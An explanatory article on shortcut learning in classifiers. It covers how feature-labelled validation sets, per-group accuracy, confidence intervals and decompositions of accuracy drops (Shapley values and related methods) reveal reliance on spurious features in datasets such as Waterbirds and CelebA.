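# Detecting shortcut learning with labelled validation data and finding where accuracy is lost

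## Shortcuts, groups and labelled validation sets

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to solve its training examples using a rule that its designers didn't intend, and that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. In a standard example, a neural network has to sort photographs into waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) and landbirds. In its training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A network that uses only the background will be right on 95% of those pictures, but it will classify a gull in a bamboo forest as a landbird.

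Classifying birds by their background is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on the training distribution (the population the training examples come from) but fails where the feature it uses no longer predicts the label. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The bird's bill, feet and plumage are *core features*, which define the intended task and still predict the label when the link between bird and background is gone. A *group* is the set of examples that share one class label and one value of a labelled feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Groups are *aligned* when the background matches the class (landbirds on land and waterbirds on water) and *conflicting* when it doesn't (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land).

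In the older statistical sense, a "spurious" correlation is one that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight, which vary together because the moon's phase drives both. Changing the tide would not brighten the night. For a classifier, the practical issue is narrower and concerns whether the link holds outside the training data.

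In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many separate failures under the name "shortcut learning". Image classifiers that recognised cows on grass missed cows on a beach. A pneumonia detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. It did badly on scans from new hospitals. Of the decision rules that fit the training examples, only some also fit new examples from the same source, and only a few of those still work when the source changes. Geirhos and colleagues call the rules that fail at this last step shortcuts.

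"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, which was the intended rule, by counting white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. All three rules also work on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule a network learned. A small network learned location, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the shapes were moved.

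Practitioners usually divide their data into three sets. They fit the network's weights to the training set, use the validation set for decisions such as when to stop training or which model to keep, and save the test set for a final measurement. If all three are random draws from one collection, they contain the same correlations, so a shortcut works as well on the test set as it did in training. In a *feature-labelled validation set*, each example is labelled for the suspected feature as well as the class, so one can sort the examples into groups and examine the conflicting groups separately.

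A deep network computes its answer in steps called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for a given picture, called activations, are that layer's *representation* of the picture. The last layer of a typical classifier computes a score *w*ₖ · *z* + *b*ₖ for each class *k*, where *z* is the representation it receives, *w*ₖ is a list of learned weights and *b*ₖ is a constant. The highest score decides the class. The last layer can use only the information in *z*, and it may give some of that information almost no weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that in networks that relied heavily on the background, *z* still held good information about the bird, and refitting the last layer on group-balanced data was enough to make the network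 use it.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

The bird example is a real dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with a species name and a pixel-level outline for every bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest.

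The 95% rule applies only to the training set. In the validation and test sets, half of each class appears on each background. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds because the dataset is small. A random validation set of 1,199 pictures with the training proportions would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on that group reliably, whereas the actual set has 133. They also note that validation data would normally be as skewed as the training data.

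CelebA is a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Sagawa and colleagues took blond hair as the class and gender as the spurious feature. Here the correlation is simply in the photographs, and nobody can paste together more blond men. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
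| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Both datasets are still in use, for instance in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), which reports the same training counts. Kirichenko and colleagues and *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2021) list the four bird counts correctly but assign them to the wrong groups, giving 3,498 for waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, give waterbirds on land as the group of 56.

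The two datasets are described in the same terms, but their shortcuts differ in strength. In Waterbirds, the background alone nearly determines the label. In CelebA's training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so "not blond" is the best guess for both, and a rule based on gender alone cannot beat always answering "not blond". Gender can change the best guess only when the evidence from the hair is unclear. Blond men clearly conflict with the correlation, but women without blond hair, the largest group, conflict with it only in the weak sense that women are more likely than men to be blond.

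### Where the feature labels come from

A professional labelling company produced CelebA's roughly eight million labels by hand, and there is no public description of its procedure. Human annotation is expensive, and these labels are less reliable than they look. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label 1,000 of the images independently. The two labellers disagreed about blond hair on 101 images and about gender on 23.

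Labelling errors like these do the most harm in small groups. Wu and colleagues also checked 500 images that CelebA labels as male and found that 4.2% of the labels were wrong. At that rate, nearly 2,900 of the 68,261 "men" in the training set would be women. If those women are blond as often as the other women in the dataset, they would make up about half of the 1,387 "blond men". This estimate is based on only 21 wrong labels, so it could be far off. Still, low accuracy on blond men may partly reflect wrong labels, and it is worth checking the images before attributing it to the network.

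Some researchers reduce annotation by having a program infer the groups. The method in *Label Efficient Group Robustness* (2024) does this using generated images of concepts such as "land background". Its average precision is 88.6% on Waterbirds and 85.2% on CelebA, so more than a tenth of the images it assigns to a group do not belong there.

Metadata, meaning records that already exist for another purpose, cost much less. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, labelled 230,697 chest X-rays for heart failure, diabetes and 18 other conditions by linking them to the diagnosis codes in hospital records, so no radiologist had to look at the images. But hospitals assign those codes at discharge, and Kim, Kim and colleagues counted a condition as present if its code appeared on any of the patient's admissions,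 so some X-rays are labelled with a disease that doctors confirmed only later. Patients without the code are counted as not having the condition, even if nobody checked for it.

A short program can often do the labelling for text data. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are a known spurious feature for contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues marked a pair as containing negation if the second sentence includes "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The program applies this rule without error, but the rule only approximates negation and misses "not".

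Compositing, the method behind Waterbirds, lets the experimenter choose the size of every group, but it requires an outline of each object. CUB came with outlines. Where none exist, a few hundred hand-labelled images can be enough to train a second network to find the foreground. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) needed 287 for Waterbirds. The typical errors come from the source images and their labels. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some of the background photographs already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird, and that some landbirds were put in the waterbird class because of similar species names. CUB's species labels also contain mistakes, which *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) corrects in a revised version.

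After the clean-up of such errors in *MaskTune*, ordinary training reached 80.8% accuracy in its worst group, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. Differences in training, rather than the clean-up, probably explain much of this gap, because Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% from ordinary training with the original group sizes.

The easiest way to get feature labels is to insert a known cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, blended a small handwritten digit into the upper-left corner of each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the clean version of the data, the digit is random. In the skewed version, they replaced it with the digit that matches the class in 127 of every 128 images, or in 15 of every 16 in a milder variant. The feature labels are exact because the experimenters inserted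 the feature themselves, and producing them takes only a few lines of code. However, a digit in a fixed corner may be much easier to learn than a forest or a hospital's scanner, so the result is weak evidence about features that were already in the photographs.

### Correlation, representation and reliance

The claims that waterbirds mostly appear on water, that the network represents the water, and that the network uses the water each need their own evidence. It is easy to treat evidence for the first claim as if it established the third.

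*Correlation* is a property of the data, so it can be measured by counting examples, without a network. A label *y* and a feature value *a* are correlated in the training data when P(*y* | *a*) differs from P(*y*). In Waterbirds, 23.2% of all training pictures show a waterbird, but 85.2% of those with a water background do. *Representation* concerns a network's activations. A feature is *decodable* from a layer if a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict the feature from that layer's activations. *Reliance* concerns the network's outputs. A network relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest of the input held fixed, changes its predictions.

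Published definitions do not always distinguish a correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark of images with controlled backgrounds, calls a correlated feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class, so its definition includes reliance. Geirhos and colleagues are more careful, and distinguish a "shortcut opportunity" in the data from the decision rule that a network learns.

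A network can leave a spurious feature unused even when it predicts the class perfectly in training. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) made images from two halves. The bottom half showed the core feature, a coat or a dress. The top half showed a spurious feature that matched the class in every training image. This was a handwritten 0 or 1 in one dataset and an airplane or a car in another. They trained the same kind of image network on each dataset, then blanked out the top half at test time. Accuracy fell from 99.95% to 50.75%, about chance for two classes, without the digits, but only from 99.12% to 98.95% without the airplanes and cars.

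Murali and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each feature is to learn. They measured difficulty by the number of layers a network needs before its classification of a picture settles, which averaged 2.2 for the digits, 3.9 for the clothes and 6.8 for the airplanes and cars. The network followed whichever half was easier. However, blanking the top half shows only that the network can classify pictures without it. An airplane in the top half of a picture from the "car" class might still have affected the network's answer.

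Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, come closer to the definition of reliance because they edit the feature itself. They worked with MultiNLI and the language models BERT and RoBERTa. In their test, another language model rewrites a sentence pair to remove a suspicious word pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and they compare the classifier's probabilities before and after. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplies the odds of the label "contradiction" by ten in the training data, but it failed the test for both models. Three other patterns tied to contradiction moved BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's. Counting patterns in the dataset could not have revealed that difference, since both models trained on the same sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit that removes a pattern can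 also change other things about the sentence.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) noted in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a model may encode a patient's race or sex, and that it was unclear how to establish whether the model uses that information. Kim and colleagues measured encoding and use separately, using AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe predicted sex from the X-ray representations with an AUROC of 0.942. When they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear formula can predict from sex and refitted the disease classifier, the classifier's AUROC dropped by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the disease classifier's AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute.

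The subtraction was linear, though, and a small neural network could still predict sex from what remained, with an AUROC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the removal for five attributes with a nonlinear method. Removing sex or race again had the smallest effects, each about a fifth as large as the effect of removing heart failure, but they were no longer quite zero.

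## What overall accuracy hides, and how to divide a fall in it

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies in the groups. Suppose a validation set has *N* examples, *N*(*g*) of them in group *g*, and a model classifies *C*(*g*) of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is then

*A* = Σ *C*(*g*) / *N* = Σ [*N*(*g*) / *N*] × [*C*(*g*) / *N*(*g*)] = Σ *p*(*g*) × *a*(*g*)

where the sums run over all groups, *p*(*g*) is the group's share of the examples and *a*(*g*) is the accuracy in it. A model can therefore fail in a small group at almost no cost to the total. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds, and a network that misclassified every one of them could still reach 98.8%.

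The identity holds for any way of sorting the examples, so for a short example one can put all aligned examples together and all conflicting ones together. Here are two models:

| | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, conflicting | Overall, 95% aligned | Overall, 50% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 40% | 96.05% | 69.5% |
| Model B | 96.05% | 96.05% | 96.05% | 96.05% |

When 95% of the examples are aligned, Model A scores 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 40 = 96.05%, the same as Model B. When aligned and conflicting examples are equally common, the two models' overall accuracies differ by more than 26 points. A model that scores 96.05% overall on the 95% aligned data could have any accuracy on conflicting examples from 21%, if it gets every aligned example right, to 100%.

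A random validation set has the same group shares as the training set, and so the same correlation. Overall accuracy on it can't distinguish Model A from Model B, and can favour the wrong model. At these shares, one point of accuracy on aligned examples counts as much as 19 points on conflicting ones. A third model that scored 95.5% on both kinds would have lower overall accuracy than Model A, although it would get more than twice as many conflicting examples right. Using accuracy on such a set to choose when to stop training, or which network to keep, therefore favours the shortcut.

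### Harmful and benign spurious features

The two-part images of Murali and colleagues are the limiting case. Because the spurious top half always matched the class, the validation images included no conflicting examples, and validation accuracy was simply accuracy on aligned examples. Murali and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, four times on each of six such datasets. They then compared its validation accuracy with its accuracy after they had blanked out the top half:

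| Core feature (bottom half) | Spurious feature (top half) | Was the spurious feature harder to learn? | Validation accuracy | Accuracy with top half blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress | Airplane or car | Yes | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Coat or dress | Handwritten 0 or 1 | No | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Japanese character | Airplane or car | Yes | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Japanese character | Handwritten 0 or 1 | No | 99.97% | 50.48% |
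| Handwritten 0 or 1 | Airplane or car | Yes | 99.74% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1 | Japanese character, one class marked with a white patch | No | 99.97% | 68.78% |

The validation scores do not reveal the shortcut. All six are above 98.9%, and for each core feature the score is higher in the dataset where blanking the top half caused the large drop in accuracy, probably because an easy cue that is always right makes the task easier. Where the spurious feature was the harder one to learn, blanking it lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

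Murali and colleagues therefore separate harmful spurious features from benign ones. A spurious feature is *harmful* for a given model if breaking its link with the label in the training data would make the label harder for that model to predict, and *benign* otherwise. They again measure difficulty mainly by prediction depth, the number of layers the model needs to make the prediction.

Under this definition, the same feature can be harmful for one model and benign for another. Murali and colleagues illustrate this with a task of telling even digits from odd ones, where every even digit has a white patch at the bottom left and every odd digit has one at the bottom right. A network that processes the image in pieces and discards their positions can't use the patch, but one that keeps track of position can, and will probably learn to.

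The last row of the table shows that the definition holds only as a tendency. The patch was easier to learn than the digits, so it counts as harmful, yet average accuracy without it was well above chance, with a standard deviation of 20 points across the four runs. Murali and colleagues attribute this spread to the small gap in difficulty between the two features (1.1 layers for the patched characters and 2.2 for the digits), which let the random starting weights influence which feature a network learned. Finding no damage in one network is therefore weak evidence that the next one, trained on the same data, will be fine.

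### Dividing a fall between shares and accuracies

Suppose Model A, which scored 96.05% on its validation set, is tested on new data with equal shares of aligned and conflicting examples. It gets 97% of the aligned ones right and 35% of the conflicting ones, so its overall accuracy is 66%, a fall of 30.05 points. Both the group shares and the accuracies within the groups have changed, and we want to know how much of the fall is due to each. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, point to an older version of this problem in economics. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of 1973 divides an income gap between two populations into a part due to differences in their characteristics and a part due to differences in income for the same characteristics.

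Changing the shares and the accuracies one at a time divides the fall between them, but the size of each part depends on which changes first. If the shares change first, Model A keeps its old accuracies of 99% and 40%, and its overall accuracy falls to 69.5%. The shares then account for 26.55 points of the fall and the accuracies for the remaining 3.5. If the accuracies change first, overall accuracy falls to 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 35 = 93.9%, so the accuracies account for 2.15 points and the shares for 27.9.

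The two answers differ by 1.35 points, which come from both changes acting together. The gap between the groups widened by 3 points, from 59 to 62, while the conflicting share grew by 0.45, and 3 × 0.45 = 1.35. This amount is included in the effect of whichever change is counted second.

Averaging the two orders gives 27.225 points for the shares and 2.825 for the accuracies. These are the *Shapley values* of the two changes, named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed the rule for dividing what a group of players earns together when each player's contribution depends on who has already joined. Here the "players" are the changes. For any set *S* of changes, let *v*(*S*) be the fall in accuracy when only those changes have happened. In the example, *v* is 0 for no change, 26.55 for the shares alone, 2.15 for the accuracies alone and 30.05 for both. With *n* changes in all, the Shapley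 value of a change *d* is

φ(*d*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*d*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *d*, and |*S*| is the number of changes in *S*. The second bracket is what *d* adds when it comes right after the changes in *S*, and the first is the proportion of all orders in which that happens. For two changes each weight is one half, so the shares get ½ × 26.55 + ½ × (30.05 − 2.15) = 27.225.

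Shapley values always add up to the whole fall, and a factor that did not change, or whose change never affects accuracy, gets zero. Their sizes also stay the same if the old and new data are swapped. The "shares first" rule lacks this last property, since it assigns 26.55 points to the shares going from the old data to the new and 27.9 going back. Averaging the two figures is a convention for splitting the 1.35-point difference, and the result is not the one true figure. For Model A the choice hardly matters, because every version assigns about nine tenths of the fall to the shares. It matters more when shares and accuracies both change a lot.

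### Finer divisions, and what they assume

The shares of the four groups must add up to 100%, so no share can change alone, and this makes it hard to give each one a separate figure for its part in the fall. Waterbirds on land, for example, make up 1.2% of the training pictures and 11.1% of the test pictures. Raising only that share would bring the total to 109.9%. The other three shares can be reduced to compensate in infinitely many ways, each with its own Shapley values. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and avoids it by using conditional probabilities. For the birds, these could be the share of waterbirds among all pictures (23.2% in training, 22.2% in the test set), the share of waterbirds that are on land (5% and 50%) and the share of landbirds that are on water (5% and 50%). Each of the three can change while the others stay fixed. They also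 show that the balance of classes hardly changed and that the link between bird and background disappeared.

A distribution can be broken into conditional probabilities in more than one way. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) choose one using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which. Each variable's distribution given its direct causes is one factor, and each factor gets a Shapley value. Computing these values requires the model's accuracy on mixtures that nobody has collected, with some factors from the old data and the rest from the new. They estimate this accuracy by giving more weight to old examples that would be more common in the mixture. They get the weights by training classifiers to tell old examples from new ones.

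One test of the method used coloured handwritten digits, classed as "0 to 4" or "5 to 9", with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Each digit's colour matched its label 85% of the time. When only this percentage changed, the method attributed the whole change in an ordinary network's accuracy to the distribution of colour given label. For a second network, which was trained to protect the worst group and made little use of colour, it attributed almost none of the change to that factor. Another test used computer-generated faces, for which the altered factors were known. The method identified roughly 90% of them, but only 72% when exactly two had changed.

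The method rests on strong assumptions: the analyst knows the causal graph and observes every variable in it, the factors shift independently, and whatever occurs in the new data also occurs in the old. The analyst needs the graph because the data alone don't determine the division. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts *y* as a fixed multiple of *x*. A rise in the average *x* when *x* causes *y* can change the model's error by exactly as much as a rise in the average *y* when *y* causes *x*. The change should be attributed to *x* in the first case and to *y* in the second.

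A wrong list of factors can also hide a shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the distribution of colour given label with the overall distribution of colour, none of the fall in accuracy was ever attributed to colour, because its overall distribution had not changed. The old data must also cover the new, which is a problem for the two-part images of Murali and colleagues. These images include no conflicting examples, and reweighting cannot produce any.

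Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, need no causal graph and allow for new kinds of example. They compare the two datasets only where they overlap. Let *z* be whatever the analyst sorts examples by, with frequency *p*(*z*) in the old data and *q*(*z*) in the new. They define a shared distribution *S* in which *z* has a frequency proportional to *p*(*z*) *q*(*z*) / [*p*(*z*) + *q*(*z*)], so that a value of *z* counts only if both datasets contain it. The fall then has three parts:

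- the old accuracies averaged over the old data, minus the same accuracies averaged over *S*
- the old accuracies minus the new ones, both averaged over *S*
- the new accuracies averaged over *S*, minus the same accuracies averaged over the new data

The first and third parts come from changes in how common each *z* is, and the second comes from changes in accuracy for the same *z*. The third is large when the model does badly on examples that were rare or absent in the old data. Cai and colleagues allow *z* to be information that the model never receives, such as a group label. With groups as *z*, Model A's fall splits into 27.68 points from changes in the groups' shares and 2.37 from changes in accuracy within groups. This is a fourth division of the same 30.05 points, as correct as the other three.

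The result depends heavily on the choice of *z*. If *z* is the whole picture, almost all of the fall in a Waterbirds model's accuracy is assigned to the first and third parts, because a picture of a gull has the same label in both datasets. That is correct, but it doesn't show how much backgrounds contributed. Cai and colleagues found a related effect with satellite images, using each network's own last-layer representation as *z*. An ordinary network lost about 7.4 points on later images, all of it because some representations had become more common and others less common. A second network, trained to make its representations of old and new images alike, lost about 7 points, but 5.3 of them came from a changed link between representation and label.

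Cai and colleagues showed how such a division can be useful in a study of employment predictions. A model trained on census data from West Virginia was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. They attributed 6.3 points of the fall to a change in how people's recorded characteristics relate to employment, and about 2 points to a different mix of people. They had deliberately left education out of the data. When they added it and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Their method compares only two datasets at a time and needs some overlap between them. It also works only for averages over examples, so it can't divide a fall in worst-group accuracy.

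Feng and colleagues fix the order of the top-level changes instead of averaging over orders. The analyst picks some baseline variables, such as age and sex. First their distribution changes, then the distribution of the other inputs given the baseline, then the distribution of the outcome given all inputs. If the baseline variable were the background in Waterbirds, most of the loss would appear at the second step, where the mix of birds in front of each background changes. Within the second and third steps, Shapley values show which variables matter most by dividing among them how well they explain differences in accuracy change between kinds of people.

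The method provides confidence intervals and does not need a complete causal graph, but it must assume what form a shift takes when it affects only some variables. A model that predicted hospital readmission fell from 70% accuracy on patients in general to 53% on patients with heart failure, mainly because the inputs were distributed differently in the two groups. Comparing the averages of the inputs did not help, because nearly all of them differed significantly, but the method identified two diagnoses, both connected with drugs or substance use. A model of public health insurance fell from 84% accuracy in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the relation between inputs and outcome changed, with income as the most important variable.

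Besides the conditional probabilities, Bewley and colleagues add a way to find subgroups when nobody has named them. They fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and treat the answers as the factors. They also add an "unexplained" term, which collects every change that happens inside the final subgroups. This term averaged below 6% of the total across 250 pairs of US census datasets.

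SHAPSHIFT explains changes in a model's average prediction rather than its accuracy, but Bewley and colleagues note that it extends to any single number computed from each example. That number could be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the subgroups were the aligned and conflicting examples, the unexplained term for Model A would then be the 2.825 points from changed accuracies, or 9.4% of the fall. The present version works only on tables of data, so images would first need features that people can name. When the tree stands in for a neural network, it can assign importance to a feature the network doesn't use if that feature is correlated with one the network does use.

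### Why a fall from group shares does not prove reliance

If the shares are changed first, that change accounts for (0.95 − 0.50) × (99 − 40) = 26.55 points of Model A's fall. The calculation is the same whatever caused the 59-point gap between the groups. If the conflicting photographs were all blurred, a network that looked only at the bird could show the same gap and lose the same 26.55 points. In CelebA, wrong labels may be common among the "blond men". If so, a network that judged only hair would lose accuracy whenever that group's share grew.

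Zhang and colleagues describe a medical case in which a change in the shares of age groups raised a model's error without any sign of a shortcut. They trained the model to predict deaths in intensive care, using patients from the Midwest of the United States, and tested it on patients in the South. To create a known shift, they sampled the Midwestern training data so that patients under 63 were five times as likely to be included as older ones. Their method attributed 29.5% of the rise in error to the changed age distribution. Age is a reasonable predictor of death, but the model had seen too few older patients. When they added more of these patients to the training data, performance in the South improved by 10.8%.

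With the coloured digits, by contrast, the attribution did track reliance on colour. Changing a digit's colour doesn't make it harder to read, and the second network showed what happens when a model makes little use of colour. With photographs of real birds or patients, we rarely have such a comparison model or a cue that can change without making the image harder to classify.

A share part of zero proves just as little about whether the network uses a shortcut. The share part is zero whenever the new data have the same group shares as the old, even if the network uses only the background.

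### When overall accuracy is informative

Overall accuracy does show the damage from a shortcut when the test data are clean, meaning that the spurious feature doesn't predict the label. Conflicting examples then make up half of the test set instead of a twentieth, so Model A's failures on them lower its score much more. A low score on clean data could also mean that the pictures are hard, so it has to be compared with the score of a network of the same design, trained on clean data and tested on the same pictures. If that network scored 94% where Model A scores 69.5%, skewed training would have lowered accuracy by 24.5 points. Researchers then divide this loss among the network's layers.

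An experiment by Murali and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison affects the estimated loss. They trained a network to tell cows from birds in photographs where 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. It classified 97.2% of its training pictures correctly, but only 59.9% of test pictures in which the link was reversed. A network trained on balanced data reached 99.1% in training and 80.2% on reversed pictures. The gap of about 20 points between the two networks on reversed pictures is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to skewed training than the first network's 37-point fall. The loss on clean data would probably be smaller still, because reversed test data consist mostly of conflicting examples.

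The examples have to be held out because a network can memorise the ones it was trained on. The first network was 97.2% accurate on its training pictures, 10% of which were conflicting, so it must have classified at least 72% of the conflicting ones correctly. It scored well below that on new conflicting pictures, so it had probably memorised many of the training ones.

Even on clean data, overall accuracy is an average. A model that scores 69.5% could be right on 99% of aligned examples and 40% of conflicting ones, or on 69.5% of each. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring accuracy separately in each group.

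## Measuring accuracy in each group

With a feature-labelled validation set, measuring accuracy in each group takes five steps:

1. Cross the class label with the feature label, so that each group gets its own cell in a table.
2. Count the examples in each cell.
3. Divide the number of correct predictions in each cell by that count.
4. Attach a confidence interval to each accuracy.
5. Within each class, subtract the accuracy in the conflicting cell from the accuracy in the aligned one.

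The last step compares groups within a class because the classes may differ. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in the Waterbirds training set, so a network may tend to predict "landbird" whatever the background. Comparing landbirds on land with waterbirds on land would mix that tendency with the effect of the background. A difference in accuracy between two groups of waterbirds cannot come from that tendency, but it can have causes other than a shortcut, such as harder pictures in one group.

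In 2021, Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Just Train Twice*, reported that a network with ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 72.6% in its worst group. Here are their accuracies for all four groups, with intervals calculated from the size of the test set:

| Group | Test pictures | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 2,255 | 99.3% | 98.9–99.6% |
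| Landbird on water | 2,255 | 73.3% | 71.4–75.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 642 | 72.6% | 69.0–75.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 642 | 96.3% | 94.5–97.5% |

When the background conflicts with the bird type, accuracy drops by 26.0 points (±1.9) for landbirds and 23.7 points (±3.7) for waterbirds. Waterbirds on land have the lowest measured accuracy, although the drop is larger for landbirds. The accuracy intervals for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water overlap so much that we can't tell from this test which group is really the worst.

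These are Wilson score intervals, which *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, also uses for accuracy. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* examples, with *z* = 1.96, the interval is

[*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The simpler formula, *a* ± *z* √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), is close enough for large groups but unreliable for small ones. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the simple interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

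Liu and colleagues also reported results for CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or non-toxic. Average accuracy was 92.6%, but accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention Black people was 69.2%. The second figure is easy to mistake for the worst-group accuracy, which was 59.4%. Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) describes two versions of this test, one that keeps eight identity categories separate and one that merges them into a single yes-or-no feature, which leaves four groups. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

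### Four summaries that can disagree

Researchers usually reduce the table to one number. With *a*(*g*) and *p*(*g*) for a group's accuracy and share, as before, and *G* for the number of groups, the common choices are:

- *Worst-group accuracy*, the smallest *a*(*g*). Overall accuracy, as a weighted average, cannot fall below this value however the group shares change, as long as the accuracies within the groups stay the same.
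- *Minority-group accuracy*, the accuracy on groups that are rare in the training data. Some authors mean the single smallest group and others mean all the rare groups together.
- *Balanced accuracy*, Σ *a*(*g*) / *G*, which is the overall accuracy on a set where every group is equally large. The same name often refers to an average over classes, which needs no feature labels and can miss a shortcut.
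- The *gap between overall and balanced accuracy*, Σ [*p*(*g*) − 1/*G*] × *a*(*g*). It is large when the model does best on the most common groups.

Suppose two models have the following accuracies, and we calculate overall accuracy with the group shares of the Waterbirds training set:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99% | 92% |
| Landbird on water | 90% | 74% |
| Waterbird on land | 60% | 70% |
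| Waterbird on water | 95% | 88% |
| Overall accuracy | **97.3%** | 90.2% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | **70%** |
| Minority-group accuracy (mean of the two conflicting groups) | **75%** | 72% |
| Balanced accuracy | **86%** | 81% |
| Gap between overall and balanced accuracy | 11.3 points | **9.2 points** |

Model C is better on three of the measures and Model D on two. If "minority group" meant only waterbirds on land, Model D would also be better on the minority-group measure. Model D's smaller gap isn't an improvement, because it comes mostly from lower accuracy on the common groups. The gap is best read alongside the accuracy in each group.

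The gap also depends on how the overall figure weights each group. In this literature, "average accuracy" often weights groups by their share of the *training* set, as *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) explains. The 97.3% from Liu and colleagues is consistent with that convention. The same network would score 85.9% on a plain count of correct answers on the Waterbirds test set, where backgrounds are balanced. Its balanced accuracy is 85.4%, so the gap is 11.9 points with training-set weights and 0.5 points with the plain count.

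### Harder tests since Waterbirds

Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary training with eight or more alternatives on Waterbirds, CelebA and three newer datasets. UrbanCars has photographs of cars with two spurious features at once. SpuCoAnimals has two classes of birds and two of dogs, each with its own typical backgrounds. In SpuCoSun, the class is the type of scene and the spurious feature is an object in it. For instance, an image generator added fruit or vegetables to most residential scenes.

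| Test | Classes | Groups | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Best alternative, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 97.8% | 80.1% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 83.4% | 78.7% | 91.0% |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 96.4% | 56.8% | 84.3% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 75.8% | 39.0% | 70.1% |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 96.0% | 29.3% | 69.9% |

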